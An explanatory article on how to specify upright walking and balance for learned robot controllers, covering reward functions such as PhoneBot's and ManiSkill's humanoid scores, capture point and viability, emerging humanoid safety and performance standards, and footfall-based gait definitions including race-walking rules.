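# Specifying behaviour for learned controllers: what counts as an upright gait, and why it is hard to say in mathematics

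## What a specification is and what a learned controller is

In robotics, a specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviour of a machine is acceptable. A controller (machine-learning papers say "policy") is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what its motors do. Engineers can write that rule by hand, but in a learned controller it is a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers that are set by a training procedure. The engineer still has to define good behaviour mathematically, because a computer will evaluate the definition millions of times without anyone watching.

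Upright walking is a convenient case to study because most people can tell a good walk from a bad one at a glance, but few could write down the condition they apply.

### A walking robot and its parts

*PhoneBot* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is 48 cm tall, weighs 1.8 kg and consists of two legs, thirteen motors and an ordinary smartphone that serves as torso, sensor and computer. The controller is a neural network that runs on the phone. Fifty times a second it receives 52 numbers: the rate of rotation and the direction of gravity from the phone's motion sensor, the angle and speed of every joint, the network's previous output, the velocity the user has commanded, and a clock signal for the rhythm of the steps. It returns thirteen numbers, which set a target angle for each joint.

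The 52 numbers are sensor readings and commands, and they do not cover the full state, which is the set of physical quantities that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For example, PhoneBot has no sensor for the height of its body above the floor, its forward speed or which feet touch the ground. A simulator has all of these quantities, so during training Hou and colleagues give a larger set of 120 numbers to a second network, which estimates how well the robot is doing. This network is not used when the robot walks on a real floor.

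The gap between state and sensor readings causes problems early on, because many requirements on walking concern the state. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) points out that the usual scores for walking depend on the body's speed. A humanoid's onboard motion sensor measures acceleration, so finding the speed requires a motion-capture system or a carefully calibrated estimator.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over a period of time. When PhoneBot walks for twenty seconds, its trajectory has 1,000 time steps.

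### How training produces the controller

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximise a total score, and the reward function is the formula that gives the score for each moment. At the start the network's numbers are random and the simulated robot falls over. The training algorithm records what the robot did and what it scored, adjusts the numbers so that actions with better results become more likely, and repeats. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) gives figures for a legged robot with twelve joints. The network is small, with three layers of 128 units, but it learns from 4,096 simulated robots at once and from about two billion samples in all. At fifty steps a second, that is about fifteen months of walking. Training can still be quick. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15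 Minutes* (2025) describes training for that long on a single graphics card, with rough ground and random shoves included.

PhoneBot's reward function is a weighted sum of 27 terms. One of them pays for following the command:

4 · exp(−|v − c|² / 0.1)

Here v is the horizontal velocity of the body and c the commanded velocity, in metres per second. With a command of 0.5 m/s, a robot that matches it gets 4 points and a robot that stands still gets about 0.33. Another term penalises leaning. It equals −10 times the squared length of the horizontal part of the gravity direction, as the phone measures it, and is zero when the trunk is vertical. A tilt of 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, subtracts about 0.87 points. Other things being equal, then, a robot that could reach the commanded speed only by leaning 17 degrees would score higher by leaning. The remaining terms include ones for foot height,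 slipping, torque and jerky commands.

Other walking scores are built in much the same way. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) aims for "natural" locomotion, among other things, and uses a set of heuristic reference motions as a proxy for "natural".

### A specification as a set of trajectories

A sum of this kind only ranks trajectories, whereas a specification in the strict sense separates the acceptable ones from the rest. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) defines a task as the set of possible records of a robot's states, actions and observations in which the robot does what somebody wanted. A specification is a finite description of such a set that lets one readily compute whether a given record belongs to it.

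A first attempt for upright posture might be:

S = { trajectories in which θ(t) < 0.3 at every time t }

where θ is the tilt of the torso in radians. The condition θ(t) < 0.3 is a predicate, true or false at a given moment. The words "at every time" turn it into a condition on whole trajectories, and such words need care. Sakçak and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to work out where it is. "Eventually it always knows" and "it always eventually knows" sound alike, but a robot that keeps losing its way and finding it again meets only the latter. Put "is upright" for "knows where it is", and the looser wording accepts a robot that falls over and gets up for ever.

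A specification can be too loose, so that it allows behaviour nobody wants, or too strict, so that it excludes behaviour people would accept.

In PhoneBot, Hou and colleagues found that some of their controllers settled into a lopsided walk, with one foot always in front, the other always behind, and most of the load on a single leg. Nobody had asked for this walk, and it is hard on that leg's motors. But a specification that requires only that the robot follow the commanded velocity and not fall is too loose to rule it out.

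The set S above is too strict in some cases. Suppose someone shoves the robot, and it tips to 0.35 radians for a fifth of a second, takes a quick step and walks on. Most observers would call that a good recovery, but the trajectory lies outside S. S is also too loose, because it includes trajectories in which the robot stands upright and never takes a step. Moving the threshold trades some errors of one kind for errors of the other, but the specification needs another condition to exclude the robot that stands still.

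Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification matches what people want. In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a chapter of a software-testing textbook, Pezzè and Young (2008) observe that people write specifications and that specifications "therefore contain mistakes". They add that validation necessarily involves human judgement, which people can misunderstand or disagree about, whereas a good specification should leave no dispute about whether a given behaviour conforms. NASA makes nearly the same distinction: verification shows that a product meets each "shall" statement, and validation shows that it accomplishes its purpose in the intended environment. The motionless robot passes verification against S but fails validation, because anyone looking at it can see that it isn't doing what people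 wanted.

Not everyone uses these terms this way. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses "safety validation" to mean searching for trajectories that violate a formal property, which is closer to verification as defined above.

### Three jobs for one formula

A specification may be used to train the controller, to test it, or to support a proof about it. A single formula rarely serves all three purposes, because each has different requirements.

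Training needs a graded signal at nearly every moment, and one that is informative for a robot that cannot yet walk. A plain verdict of "walks" or "does not walk" would give the same zero to a robot that topples at once and to one that manages three steps. Bohlinger and Peters therefore shape their score with the learner in mind. Apart from a constant factor, its main term is

ā · (2ḡ − ā)

where ā is the measured acceleration of the body and ḡ the acceleration it ought to have. Multiplied out, this is the ordinary squared error with a minus sign, −(ā − ḡ)², plus ḡ². The added ḡ² does not change which acceleration scores best at that moment. It is there so that a robot that stands still gets exactly zero and has to move to earn anything. Both quantities are running averages, because the body speeds up and slows down within every normal step, and a score on the instantaneous value would penalise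 walking itself. No one would put either device into a definition of walking.

Bohlinger and Peters used a different formula to decide whether a robot had learned to walk. The average attempt had to last at least 500 of 600 time steps, and the average forward speed had to reach 0.4 m/s, in three consecutive windows of 1,000 steps. The test relies on the simulator's true velocity, which the training score does not use. It is clear-cut and easy to explain, but it would work poorly for training. It is also rather loose, since a robot with a limp could pass.

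One might try to connect the two by converting a logical condition into a number. For the set S, the natural choice is the margin, 0.3 minus the largest tilt in the trajectory, which is positive when the robot conforms and negative when it does not. Corso and colleagues review such measures and warn that they can be hard to optimise because they are not smooth and the quantities with the largest numerical values can dominate them. In a ten-second walk of 500 time steps, for example, the margin depends only on the step with the largest tilt, so reducing the tilt at the other 499 does not change it.

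*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) says that a formal verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property with a yes-or-no answer. A sum of 27 weighted terms is not such a property until somebody chooses a passing mark, and a passing mark on the total would mean little, because good tracking could make up for a bad lean. The property must also be simple enough to prove. Pezzè and Young describe the usual remedy for one that is not, which is to check a simpler condition that guarantees it. The Java programming language, for instance, rejects any program in which some path through the code uses a variable before giving it a value, even if the program could never take that path. Similarly, an analyst who cannot prove that a robot never falls may be able to prove that its tilt and rate of tilting stay inside a small region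 from which it cannot fall. That condition is a sound basis for a proof, but many good walks leave the region, and a training target that required staying inside it would rule them out for no reason that matters to the robot's users.

### Why learning makes the problem sharper

A hand-written controller needs a specification too, and that specification can be just as wrong. But an engineer who writes a walking routine builds in much that no requirements document mentions. They write the code for one step and run it for each leg in turn, so the gait comes out even. They keep joint speeds moderate to protect the gearbox. Habits like these fill many of the gaps in a specification that is too loose.

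Training has no such habits to draw on, so a requirement can reach the controller only through the score, the data or the simulator. PhoneBot has an example of each. The score has a term that penalises sliding feet. The simulator accounts for the weak motors. A simpler motor model would have overestimated the available force, so Hou and colleagues built one in which the torque for speeding up a joint falls from 0.93 to 0.08 newton-metres as the joint nears its top speed. Evenness between the legs came from the data. No term in the score compares the load on the two legs, and Hou and colleagues corrected the lopsided walk by adding to each batch of experience a copy with left and right exchanged. The average difference in torque between the legs fell from about 20 per cent in five training runs without the copies to 3 per cent in five runs with them. Uneven ground appeared in none of the three,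 and Hou and colleagues list flat-terrain training among the robot's limitations.

Controllers trained with mirrored copies scored higher than the lopsided walkers on the same reward function, so the function did favour the even gait, and training without the copies had got stuck before reaching it. An unwanted behaviour may come from a faulty specification or from an incomplete search, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone. Specification gaming, by contrast, is behaviour that satisfies the written specification, or scores well on it, but misses its purpose.

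In 2016, Seshia and colleagues named five obstacles to building AI systems with proofs of correctness: modelling the environment, stating the specification, modelling a system that learns, generating training data, and scaling up the proof methods. They noted that good specifications were known to be hard to write even in fields where formal proof had succeeded, and that learning made the problem worse. Their example was the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. It is far from clear what mathematical condition such a component should meet, or what language to write it in. They proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. They thought this would be easier in many, if not most, cases.

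Half of this advice applies directly to walking. The requirement can concern the movement of the whole robot, so nobody needs to say which thirteen numbers PhoneBot's network should return for a given 52. The other half depends on how easily one can describe the behaviour of the whole system, which varies a great deal between tasks. Ten years on, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still count "even defining properties of interest" among the difficulties with learned systems. Their examples range from not colliding with pedestrians to being polite and letting people pass where the culture expects it. An upright gait falls somewhere between these in difficulty. One can measure the physical quantities involved, at least in a simulator, but no threshold on a single quantity picks out the walks that people would accept.

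## Defining upright posture and balance

The tilt limit of 0.3 radians in the set S was only an illustration. The DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated tasks that researchers use to compare learning algorithms, includes a humanoid with a more developed definition of upright posture. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* is a copy of that humanoid's tasks, adapted for another simulator. The simulated robot has 21 joints, and its controller acts 40 times a second for at most 1,000 steps, or 25 seconds.

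### A score for posture at one moment

The definition uses u, the cosine of the angle between the torso's long axis and the vertical. It is 1 for a vertical torso, 0 for a horizontal one and −1 for a torso that is upside down. The uprightness term U is

U = 1 when u ≥ 0.9

U = (u + 1) / 1.9 when u < 0.9

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a tilt of about 26 degrees, or 0.45 radians, so it is easier to get the full score than to be in S. Beyond 26 degrees the term falls slowly. A torso at 60 degrees gets 0.79, and a horizontal torso gets 1/1.9, or about 0.53.

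Giving more than half marks for lying down is useful in a training score, though it would be a mistake in a definition of "upright". The term increases with u all the way from u = −1, so any movement that raises the torso improves it, even from upside down. PhoneBot's penalty for leaning lacks this property because it grows with the squared sine of the tilt. It is largest when the trunk is horizontal and returns to zero when the robot is exactly upside down. That matters little for a robot that only has to stay on its feet, but if a robot had to get up from beyond horizontal, the penalty would favour tipping further over.

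A robot sitting on the floor can have a vertical torso, so the Control Suite adds a term H for the height h of the head. It is 1 when the head is at least 1.4 m up. Below that it follows a bell-shaped curve, the Control Suite's default, which drops to 0.1 when the head is 0.35 m too low:

H = 0.1 ^ ( ((1.4 − h) / 0.35)² )

ManiSkill's code multiplies the two terms. The table gives the result for some poses, with plausible head heights for a robot of this size.

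| Pose | U | H | U · H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing straight, head at 1.5 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stooping, torso at 30 degrees, head at 1.3 m | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Squatting, torso vertical, head at 1.05 m | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bent double on straight legs, torso horizontal, head at 0.9 m | 0.53 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Lying on the floor, head at 0.15 m | 0.53 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Multiplying the terms works like a soft "and", because one factor near zero makes the whole product small. If the code averaged the terms instead, the robot bent double would score 0.27 rather than 0.005.

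However, when the robot is on the floor, H is about one ten-trillionth, and multiplying by it removes almost all of the slope that U was supposed to provide. The robot can raise its torso a long way with almost no change in the total. ManiSkill avoids this problem by starting the robot on its feet and ending the attempt when the torso drops too low. The file also contains an inactive, harder version of the tasks, in which the robot starts in a random orientation with random joint angles. In that version, the robot would often be in positions where the score is nearly flat.

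For the walking task, ManiSkill multiplies U · H by two more factors. One is the forward speed of the robot's centre of mass (the average position of all its mass) in metres per second, limited to between 0 and 1. The other falls from 1 to 0.8 as the motor commands grow. The score at each moment is (1 + P) / 2, where P is the product of all four factors, so a robot that stands still gets 0.5 and a perfect walker gets 1.

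A written requirement can easily differ from the code that implements it, as the condition for ending an attempt shows. According to the task description, the robot fails if its torso height leaves the range from 0.7 to 1.0 m, but the code uses 0.7 to 2.0 m. The robot starts with its torso at 1.3 m, so a check that followed the description would fail every attempt at the first step. The code is sensible and the description is wrong, but someone who read only the description would misunderstand the specification the controller trained on.

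### What passes without being an upright walk

The numbers 1.4 m and 0.7 m are specific to one body and one floor. PhoneBot, at 48 cm, could never reach the required head height. The code also measures height in the simulator's fixed coordinates rather than from the ground under the robot. This makes no difference on ManiSkill's flat floor, but a robot with perfect posture would lose score with every step down a staircase, and a crawling robot would pass on a high enough platform.

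Even where the floor is flat, a robot can satisfy both posture terms while hanging from a safety gantry with its feet off the ground, standing on one leg, jogging on the spot or flailing its arms. It can also satisfy them while permanently bent 25 degrees to one side at the waist, because the cosine is the same for every direction of lean. People lean forward that far when they climb a hill, but few would call a permanent sideways lean upright.

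The speed factor excludes standing still but allows many other movements. It sets no upper limit on speed, so running earns full marks in the walking task. It measures speed along a fixed line on the floor, regardless of which way the torso faces, so the robot can go sideways or backwards. The robot can also hop with its feet together, because the score does not depend on the order in which the feet touch the ground (the next section covers footfall patterns). ManiSkill switches off every contact except those between the feet and the floor, so one thigh can pass through the other. A gait that depended on this would score well in simulation but be impossible on a real robot.

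ManiSkill's running task uses neither posture term. Its score depends on forward speed and effort, plus a constant for each step the robot survives. Only the check on torso height keeps the robot off the floor, and a robot that can run bent double is not penalised for doing so.

A more serious case is a robot in the middle of a fall. Suppose a stiff robot topples forward about its ankles, with its head 1.5 m and its centre of mass 0.9 m from the ankles. At a tilt of 20 degrees, u is 0.94 and the head is still 1.41 m up, so U and H are both 1. If the robot started almost from rest and we treat its mass as a single point, its centre of mass is moving forward at about 0.97 m/s, almost exactly the speed the walking task rewards. The robot gets nearly the full score for that moment, and about half a second later it hits the ground. The fall lowers the total score for the attempt, because the attempt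 ends and the robot earns nothing more. But no function of tilt, head height and speed at that moment could distinguish this robot from a good walker with the same three readings.

A person can also be balanced without being upright. Someone who leans into the boot of a car has a nearly horizontal torso but is in no danger of falling, because the hips move back as the shoulders go forward. We therefore need different quantities to describe balance and posture.

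### Balance and the capture point

The oldest of these is the support polygon, the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around every point where the robot touches the floor. With one foot down, it is roughly the outline of the sole, and with two feet down, it also includes the ground between them. A robot can stay at rest on level ground only if its centre of mass is directly above this area. The person at the car boot stays balanced because their centre of mass remains above their feet.

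For a moving robot the rule is not enough, because a robot can have its centre of mass above its feet and be moving too fast to stop there. The usual way to account for speed is to treat the robot as a pendulum standing on its end. All the mass sits at one point, at a constant height z above the floor. The floor pushes on the foot over an area, but the effect is the same as that of a single push at one point, the centre of pressure. Call its position p and the position of the centre of mass x, both measured along the floor in the direction of movement. The acceleration of the centre of mass is then

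a = (g / z) · (x − p)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the centre of mass is ahead of the centre of pressure, it speeds up forwards. To brake, the robot must press down ahead of its centre of mass, for instance with its toes. The foot can push on the floor but cannot pull on it, so p always lies within the support polygon, and this limits how hard the robot can brake.

How far ahead must it press to come to a complete stop? The answer is the capture point,

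q = x + v · √(z / g)

where v is the speed of the centre of mass. To see why, write T for √(z / g), which is a length of time. The capture point changes at the rate v + a · T, and putting in the formula for a gives

rate of change of q = (q − p) / T

If the robot places its centre of pressure exactly on the capture point, the right-hand side is zero and q stays where it is. The centre of mass then slows as it approaches q and comes to rest above it. If the centre of pressure is behind q, q moves away from it, and speeds up as the distance grows. So the robot can stop without a step only if the capture point lies within the support polygon.

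Suppose a robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m high and moving forward at 0.5 m/s, and its toes are 0.12 m ahead of the centre of mass. T is about 0.30 seconds, so the capture point is about 0.15 m ahead of the centre of mass. Even if the torso is vertical and the centre of mass is above the foot, the robot must step because the capture point is about 3 cm beyond the toes. At any speed below about 0.40 m/s, it could have stopped without stepping.

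It must also step soon, because even with the centre of pressure as far forward as possible, at the tips of the toes, the capture point's distance beyond them doubles every 0.21 seconds. After 0.4 seconds the capture point is 0.24 m ahead of where the centre of mass started, which is an easy step. After 0.8 seconds it is 0.56 m ahead.

A smaller robot has less time to correct its balance. If PhoneBot's centre of mass were 0.3 m above the ground, the overshoot would double every 0.12 seconds, and its controller issues only about six commands in that time.

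The pendulum model assumes that the ground is flat and level and that the foot does not slip. It treats the legs as weightless, so swinging one forward does not disturb the body. It also assumes that the centre of mass stays at a constant height and that the body does not rotate, which rules out windmilling the arms or bending sharply at the hips. Real robots and people do both, and either movement can prevent a fall when the capture point is slightly outside the support polygon. The "must step" in the example above is therefore strictly true only within the model, and a robot with strong hips might recover from a 3 cm overshoot without stepping. A slippery floor or weak ankles make balancing harder than the model predicts, because the robot cannot brake as hard as the formula assumes.

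On a real robot, any error in the estimated speed causes an error in the capture point. When T is 0.30 seconds, a speed error of 0.1 m/s shifts the capture point by 3 cm, which equals the overshoot in the example.

### From one step to never falling

A definition of balance that requires the capture point to stay inside the support polygon at all times would rule out ordinary walking. At 1 m/s, the capture point of the robot above is 0.30 m ahead of its centre of mass, well beyond its toes for much of each step. People walk the same way, tipping forward and putting a foot down in time to avoid falling.

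A looser condition is one-step capturability, which a state meets if the robot can take a single step that brings the capture point within the new support polygon, after which it can stop. Whether such a step exists depends on the legs as well as on gravity. Suppose the free foot needs 0.4 seconds to land and its toes can then reach 0.6 m ahead of where the centre of mass started. From the same stance as before, the robot can recover with one step from any speed up to about 0.82 m/s. If weak motors make the step slower, the limit falls.

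One can extend the condition to two steps, three steps and so on, and each version accepts every state that the previous one did and usually more. Taking this idea to its limit leads to viability. A state is viable if the robot can act from then on so that it never falls. The robot need not be able to stop, so a state from which it could keep running but never slow down safely would still be viable.

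Viability is the closest of these ideas to what people mean by "it won't fall over", but it is the hardest to use. It requires a definition of a fall that excludes lying down on purpose. Whether a state is viable also depends on the terrain ahead and on which shoves are possible. And nobody can simply tabulate the viable states of a real robot. Describing a robot with thirteen joints takes 38 numbers, with an angle and a speed for each joint and twelve more for the position, orientation and motion of the body. A table with only ten values for each number would have 10³⁸ entries.

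Viability is also a property of the state, not of the controller. A state is viable if some sequence of motor commands would keep the robot up, but a learned controller may not find that sequence. Walking robots fall from viable states early in training. A controller should therefore be required to keep the robot within the viable states, or within some smaller set that an engineer can compute. One candidate is the set of one-step capturable states. This criterion is stricter than necessary because it rejects states from which two quick steps would prevent a fall, but an engineer can calculate it within the pendulum model.

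### Attempts to write balance into standards

A manufacturer that wants to sell a humanoid needs a definition of balance that customers and regulators accept. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group spent 18 months looking for gaps in the existing rules, and *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents its findings. The group found that current standards had no cohesive definition of stability. Engineers call a system stable if it settles into a fixed equilibrium, while the public calls a machine stable if it does no harm. People who build humanoids mean that the robot can walk without toppling, or at least manage the risk as humans do. The group also found that no published standard covered how to measure balance, although every humanoid has to control it.

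Most safety standards for robots rest on an unwritten assumption that the base is fixed to the floor or stands stably on its own. An industrial arm is safe once its brakes are on and its power is off, whereas a humanoid in that condition may fall on someone. The international standard for personal care robots mentions "excessive leaning when in motion", which is close to a posture requirement, but it refers to wheelchair standards for its tests. One American standard for industrial mobile robots is broad enough to include legged machines and requires stable operation during travel, but the only cause of instability it covers is a load that is too heavy or too far out.

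Machinery standards express safety as a maximum probability of dangerous failure per hour, which suits a sensor or a relay but not a robot that can fall. Prather and Keller note that a fall depends on what the robot is doing and where, and can happen even when every component is working. A success rate for a given behaviour under given conditions would describe the risk better.

The group proposed six tests as a starting point for a robot that picks up, moves and puts down loads in a factory.

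| Proposed test | What the robot does | Examples of measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | Holds a pose on flat, sloping or uneven ground while someone pushes or pulls it | Largest force withstood, sway angle, recovery time |
| Dynamic walking | Walks over varied ground and around obstacles | Speed, variation between steps, stumbles and falls, energy |
| Load carrying | Carries loads of different weight and shape | Largest load, stability margin, fall rate |
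| Manipulation | Picks, places and assembles objects while standing | Accuracy, completion time, stability margin |
| Fall recovery | Gets to a safe state after a fall or a deliberate upset | Success rate, recovery time, impact forces, final pose |
| Human interaction | Hands over objects or guides a person | Contact forces, stability margin, ratings of comfort and safety |

Half of these tests require a "stability margin", which no standard yet defines. The proposal is otherwise practical, because anyone can count falls and time a recovery without agreeing on a theory of balance. Upright posture is a very small part of the proposal. Sway angle is one measurement among many, and a robot that ends its fall curled up on the floor can pass the recovery test.

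Prather and Keller concede that tasks, terrain and disturbances can combine in far more ways than anyone could write tests for. Nor has anyone shown that a robot that does well in the tests will do well at work, particularly when it performs several tasks at once. Prather and Keller therefore want measures of balance that apply to any task. They object to most existing measures, including the capture point, because these describe only the present instant. Such measures are useful for reviewing a finished movement, but standards require that no movement destabilise the robot, and knowing that in advance requires predicting what the planned movement will do.

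The capture point predicts where the robot would come to rest if it did nothing but brake, but it takes no account of the robot's planned movements. A robot standing still in front of a heavy box has its capture point safely between its feet, even if it is about to lift the box and topple forward. One-step capturability looks further ahead, and some controllers already use it to constrain where the feet go. Prather and Keller regard it as a minimum condition for a stable action, but it does not measure how stable the robot is in a way that a planner could maximise or a manufacturer could report. In principle, stability could be graded by the largest shove from which the robot could recover, but that would vary with the shove's direction and its timing within the step.

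One of Prather and Keller's illustrations requires no measure of balance because it treats a fall as possible at any moment. It draws a zone around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched according to its velocity. If a person enters the zone, the robot plants both feet and almost stops moving, ideally in a pose from which it would fall away from the person. The average humanoid in the group's survey is 163 cm tall, so the zone would be more than three metres across. Prather and Keller do not recommend this as a standard. It would be much easier to check than viability, but it would keep humanoids out of most of the places where they are meant to be used.

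According to Prather's slides, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, ASTM, IEEE and the American measurement institute NIST define how to measure stability, while the international body ISO and its American counterpart ANSI write the safety rules. The main safety project is ISO 25785-1. According to its proposal, on the website of the British standards body BSI, existing standards for driverless trucks, industrial robots and personal care robots all leave out industrial machines that balance themselves. ISO gives the scope as robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. An inspector can apply this definition by asking what happens when the power goes off. The definition determines which machines the rules apply to, but not how well they must balance. The scope covers workplaces where public access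 is prohibited or restricted, but not homes or pavements.

The project began in May 2025. By February 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 expected publication around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. ISO (2025) lists the text as a working draft, but it has since become a committee draft, which the committee's members are reviewing. At least one more round of comment and voting remains before publication.

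Work on measurement has moved faster. Another ISO project, on the performance of legged robots, was in its final stages when the IEEE group reported. ISO has since published the resulting standard, as 李 (2026) reported in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*. It is the first international standard for legged robots, and experts from China led the work. It covers stairs, slopes and obstacles as well as flat ground, because a robot that walks well on one may do badly on another. It also assesses perception and decisions in tasks such as inspection and rescue.

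Qiao Bo, who convenes ISO's study group on legged robots, explained why the standard was needed in 经济日报's *为全球机器人产业贡献“中国方案”* (2026). Companies had no common test environment and no way to separate the factors that affect a robot's movement, so their figures did not match, and buyers relied on impressions and videos. The World Humanoid Robot Games used the standard's methods for scoring before it was published, and a Chinese certification scheme adopted its measures. The standard makes it possible to compare two robots' performance, but how much stability a robot needs to work safely beside people remains a question for ISO 25785-1.

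ASTM, a standards organisation based in the United States, has a narrower project on how robots respond to being pushed. Prather, who directs its robotics programmes, told Robotics 24/7 that "the most common test method for legged robotics currently is a hockey stick." One tester may push harder than another, and in the pendulum model that difference can decide whether the robot has to step. For a standing robot of 66 kg with the dimensions used above, a shove of about 26 newton-seconds (roughly 100 newtons for a quarter of a second) produces a speed of 0.40 m/s, and the robot can only just stop without stepping. A shove a quarter stronger produces 0.5 m/s, and the robot has to step. A repeatable test has to fix the push's strength, duration, direction and height on the body, and the phase of the step in which it lands.

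ASTM began work on such a test on 22 June 2023, according to its *New Test Methods for Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023). In September 2025 the test was the only item listed on ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems*, and the subcommittee had no standard in force. In February 2026 the test's entry still showed no ballot. Bowen Weng, the technical contact, said in ASTM's announcement (2023) that the aim was to evaluate stability, "i.e., walking without falling-over".

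"Falling over" and "walking" both need definitions before a laboratory can apply them. A laboratory could define falling over by the height of the torso, as ManiSkill does, or by contact between the floor and anything but the feet. The two definitions would give different results for a robot that stumbles, puts a hand down and walks on. Walking is harder to define because neither posture nor balance determines what the feet do. A robot that hops away from every shove and never falls would have excellent stability by any of the measures above.

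## Defining a gait as a pattern of footfalls

A gait is a repeating pattern in which the feet touch and leave the ground, and one full repetition is a stride. Within a stride, each foot has a stance phase, when it is on the ground, and a swing phase, when it is in the air.

### Duty factor, phase and flight

Two numbers describe most two-legged gaits. The duty factor, β, is the fraction of a stride during which a given foot is on the ground. The phase offset is the delay between one foot landing and the other, also as a fraction of a stride. The table divides a stride into ten equal parts, and a dot means the foot is down.

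| Gait and foot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk (β = 0.6), left | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – | – |
| Walk (β = 0.6), right | ● | – | – | – | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |
| Run (β = 0.4), left | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Run (β = 0.4), right | – | – | – | – | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | – |
| Hop (β = 0.4), left | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – | – | – | – |
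| Hop (β = 0.4), right | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Walking and running have the same offset, one half, because the feet take turns. They differ in the duty factor. The walker has both feet down in parts 1 and 6, while the runner has both in the air in parts 5 and 10, which are the flight phases. If a stride lasts T seconds, each flight lasts

flight time = (½ − β) · T

With a stride of 0.7 seconds, the runner in the table is in the air for 0.07 seconds at each step. When β is above one half, the formula gives a negative number, and its absolute value is how long both feet are on the ground at each step.

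A duty factor below one half always means some flight, because two feet that each spend less than half the stride on the ground cannot together cover all of it. A duty factor above one half rules out flight if the feet alternate evenly, but a robot that hops with its feet together can keep them down for 60 per cent of the stride and still leave the ground for the rest. A specification of walking therefore also needs the offset between the feet.

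Some movements share features of walking and running. A person can jog slowly on bent, springy legs without ever leaving the ground. This is a walk by its duty factor, but the body is lowest when it passes over the standing foot, as in a run, whereas a walker's body is highest there. *Overground gait transitions are not sharp but involve gradually changing walk-run mixtures* (2025) reports that people changing between the two gaits mix them, even over long distances, rather than switching cleanly.

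Four feet allow more combinations. The table shows when each foot lands, as a fraction of the stride. The figures for the half-bound and gallop are examples, since those gaits allow a range of timings.

| Gait | Left front | Right front | Left hind | Right hind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Trot (diagonal pairs) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pace (pairs on one side) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
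| Bound (front pair, hind pair) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half-bound (one pair together) | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Gallop (no two together) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |

The zoologist Milton Hildebrand called a gait symmetrical if the two front feet land half a stride apart and the two hind feet do too, as in the first three rows. *Symmetry-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Versatile Quadrupedal Gait Generation* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses these offsets to train a small four-legged robot. Such definitions are easy to get wrong. The paper's text correctly describes bounding as front legs together and hind legs together, but the formula beside it pairs each front leg with the hind leg on the same side, which is a pace.

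The duty factor usually changes with speed, so a specification that fixes it may suit only a narrow range of speeds. Ding and colleagues fitted a curve to a simple model of a body on springy legs. Apart from some random variation, the duty factor falls from 0.56 near standstill to 0.40 at 0.5 m/s, crossing 0.5 at about 0.16 m/s. The landing order can stay the same throughout, so a trot may or may not have a flight phase.

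### A gait rule for people

Race walking has a written definition of walking, which competitors have reason to stretch because running would be faster. *Assessment of IAAF Racewalk Judges' Ability to Detect Legal and Non-legal Technique* (Hanley, Tucker and Bissas, 2019) sets out the rule of the sport's governing body, now called World Athletics. The rule forbids any loss of contact with the ground that is visible to the human eye. It also requires the advancing leg to be straight from first contact until the "vertical upright position", which is in effect when the torso passes over the foot. The knee requirement excludes slow jogging on springy legs, in which the runner keeps contact with the ground but bends the knee.

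Judges watch from beside the course without instruments. At the time of the study, red cards from three different judges meant disqualification or, in some events, a time penalty.

To find out what judges can see, Hanley and colleagues filmed 20 race walkers in a laboratory, ten of whom had competed at the 2016 Olympics or the 2017 World Championships. The athletes crossed three force plates, which measured contact with the ground 1,000 times a second. The researchers put the videos online and asked viewers whether each athlete was walking legally. Viewers could replay the clips but not pause or slow them. The final sample had 85 people: 13 judges at the top international level, 17 at the next, 33 with lower or national qualifications and 22 with none.

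All 20 athletes left the ground. Fewer than one in eight viewers noticed flights shorter than 0.033 seconds. Usually, no more than three in eight noticed flights of 0.040 to 0.045 seconds. Three in eight is the proportion of a championship panel needed for a disqualification. More than 85 per cent of viewers noticed flights of 0.060 seconds or longer. Viewers took longest to decide when flights lasted around 0.046 seconds.

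Qualifications made little difference to these results overall, which suggests that the limit is human vision. They mattered much more for judging the knee. The top judges' verdicts correlated strongly with the measured knee angle (0.79), while those of unqualified viewers hardly did (0.17). Viewers treated a knee as straight above about 177 degrees, although the rule gives no angle.

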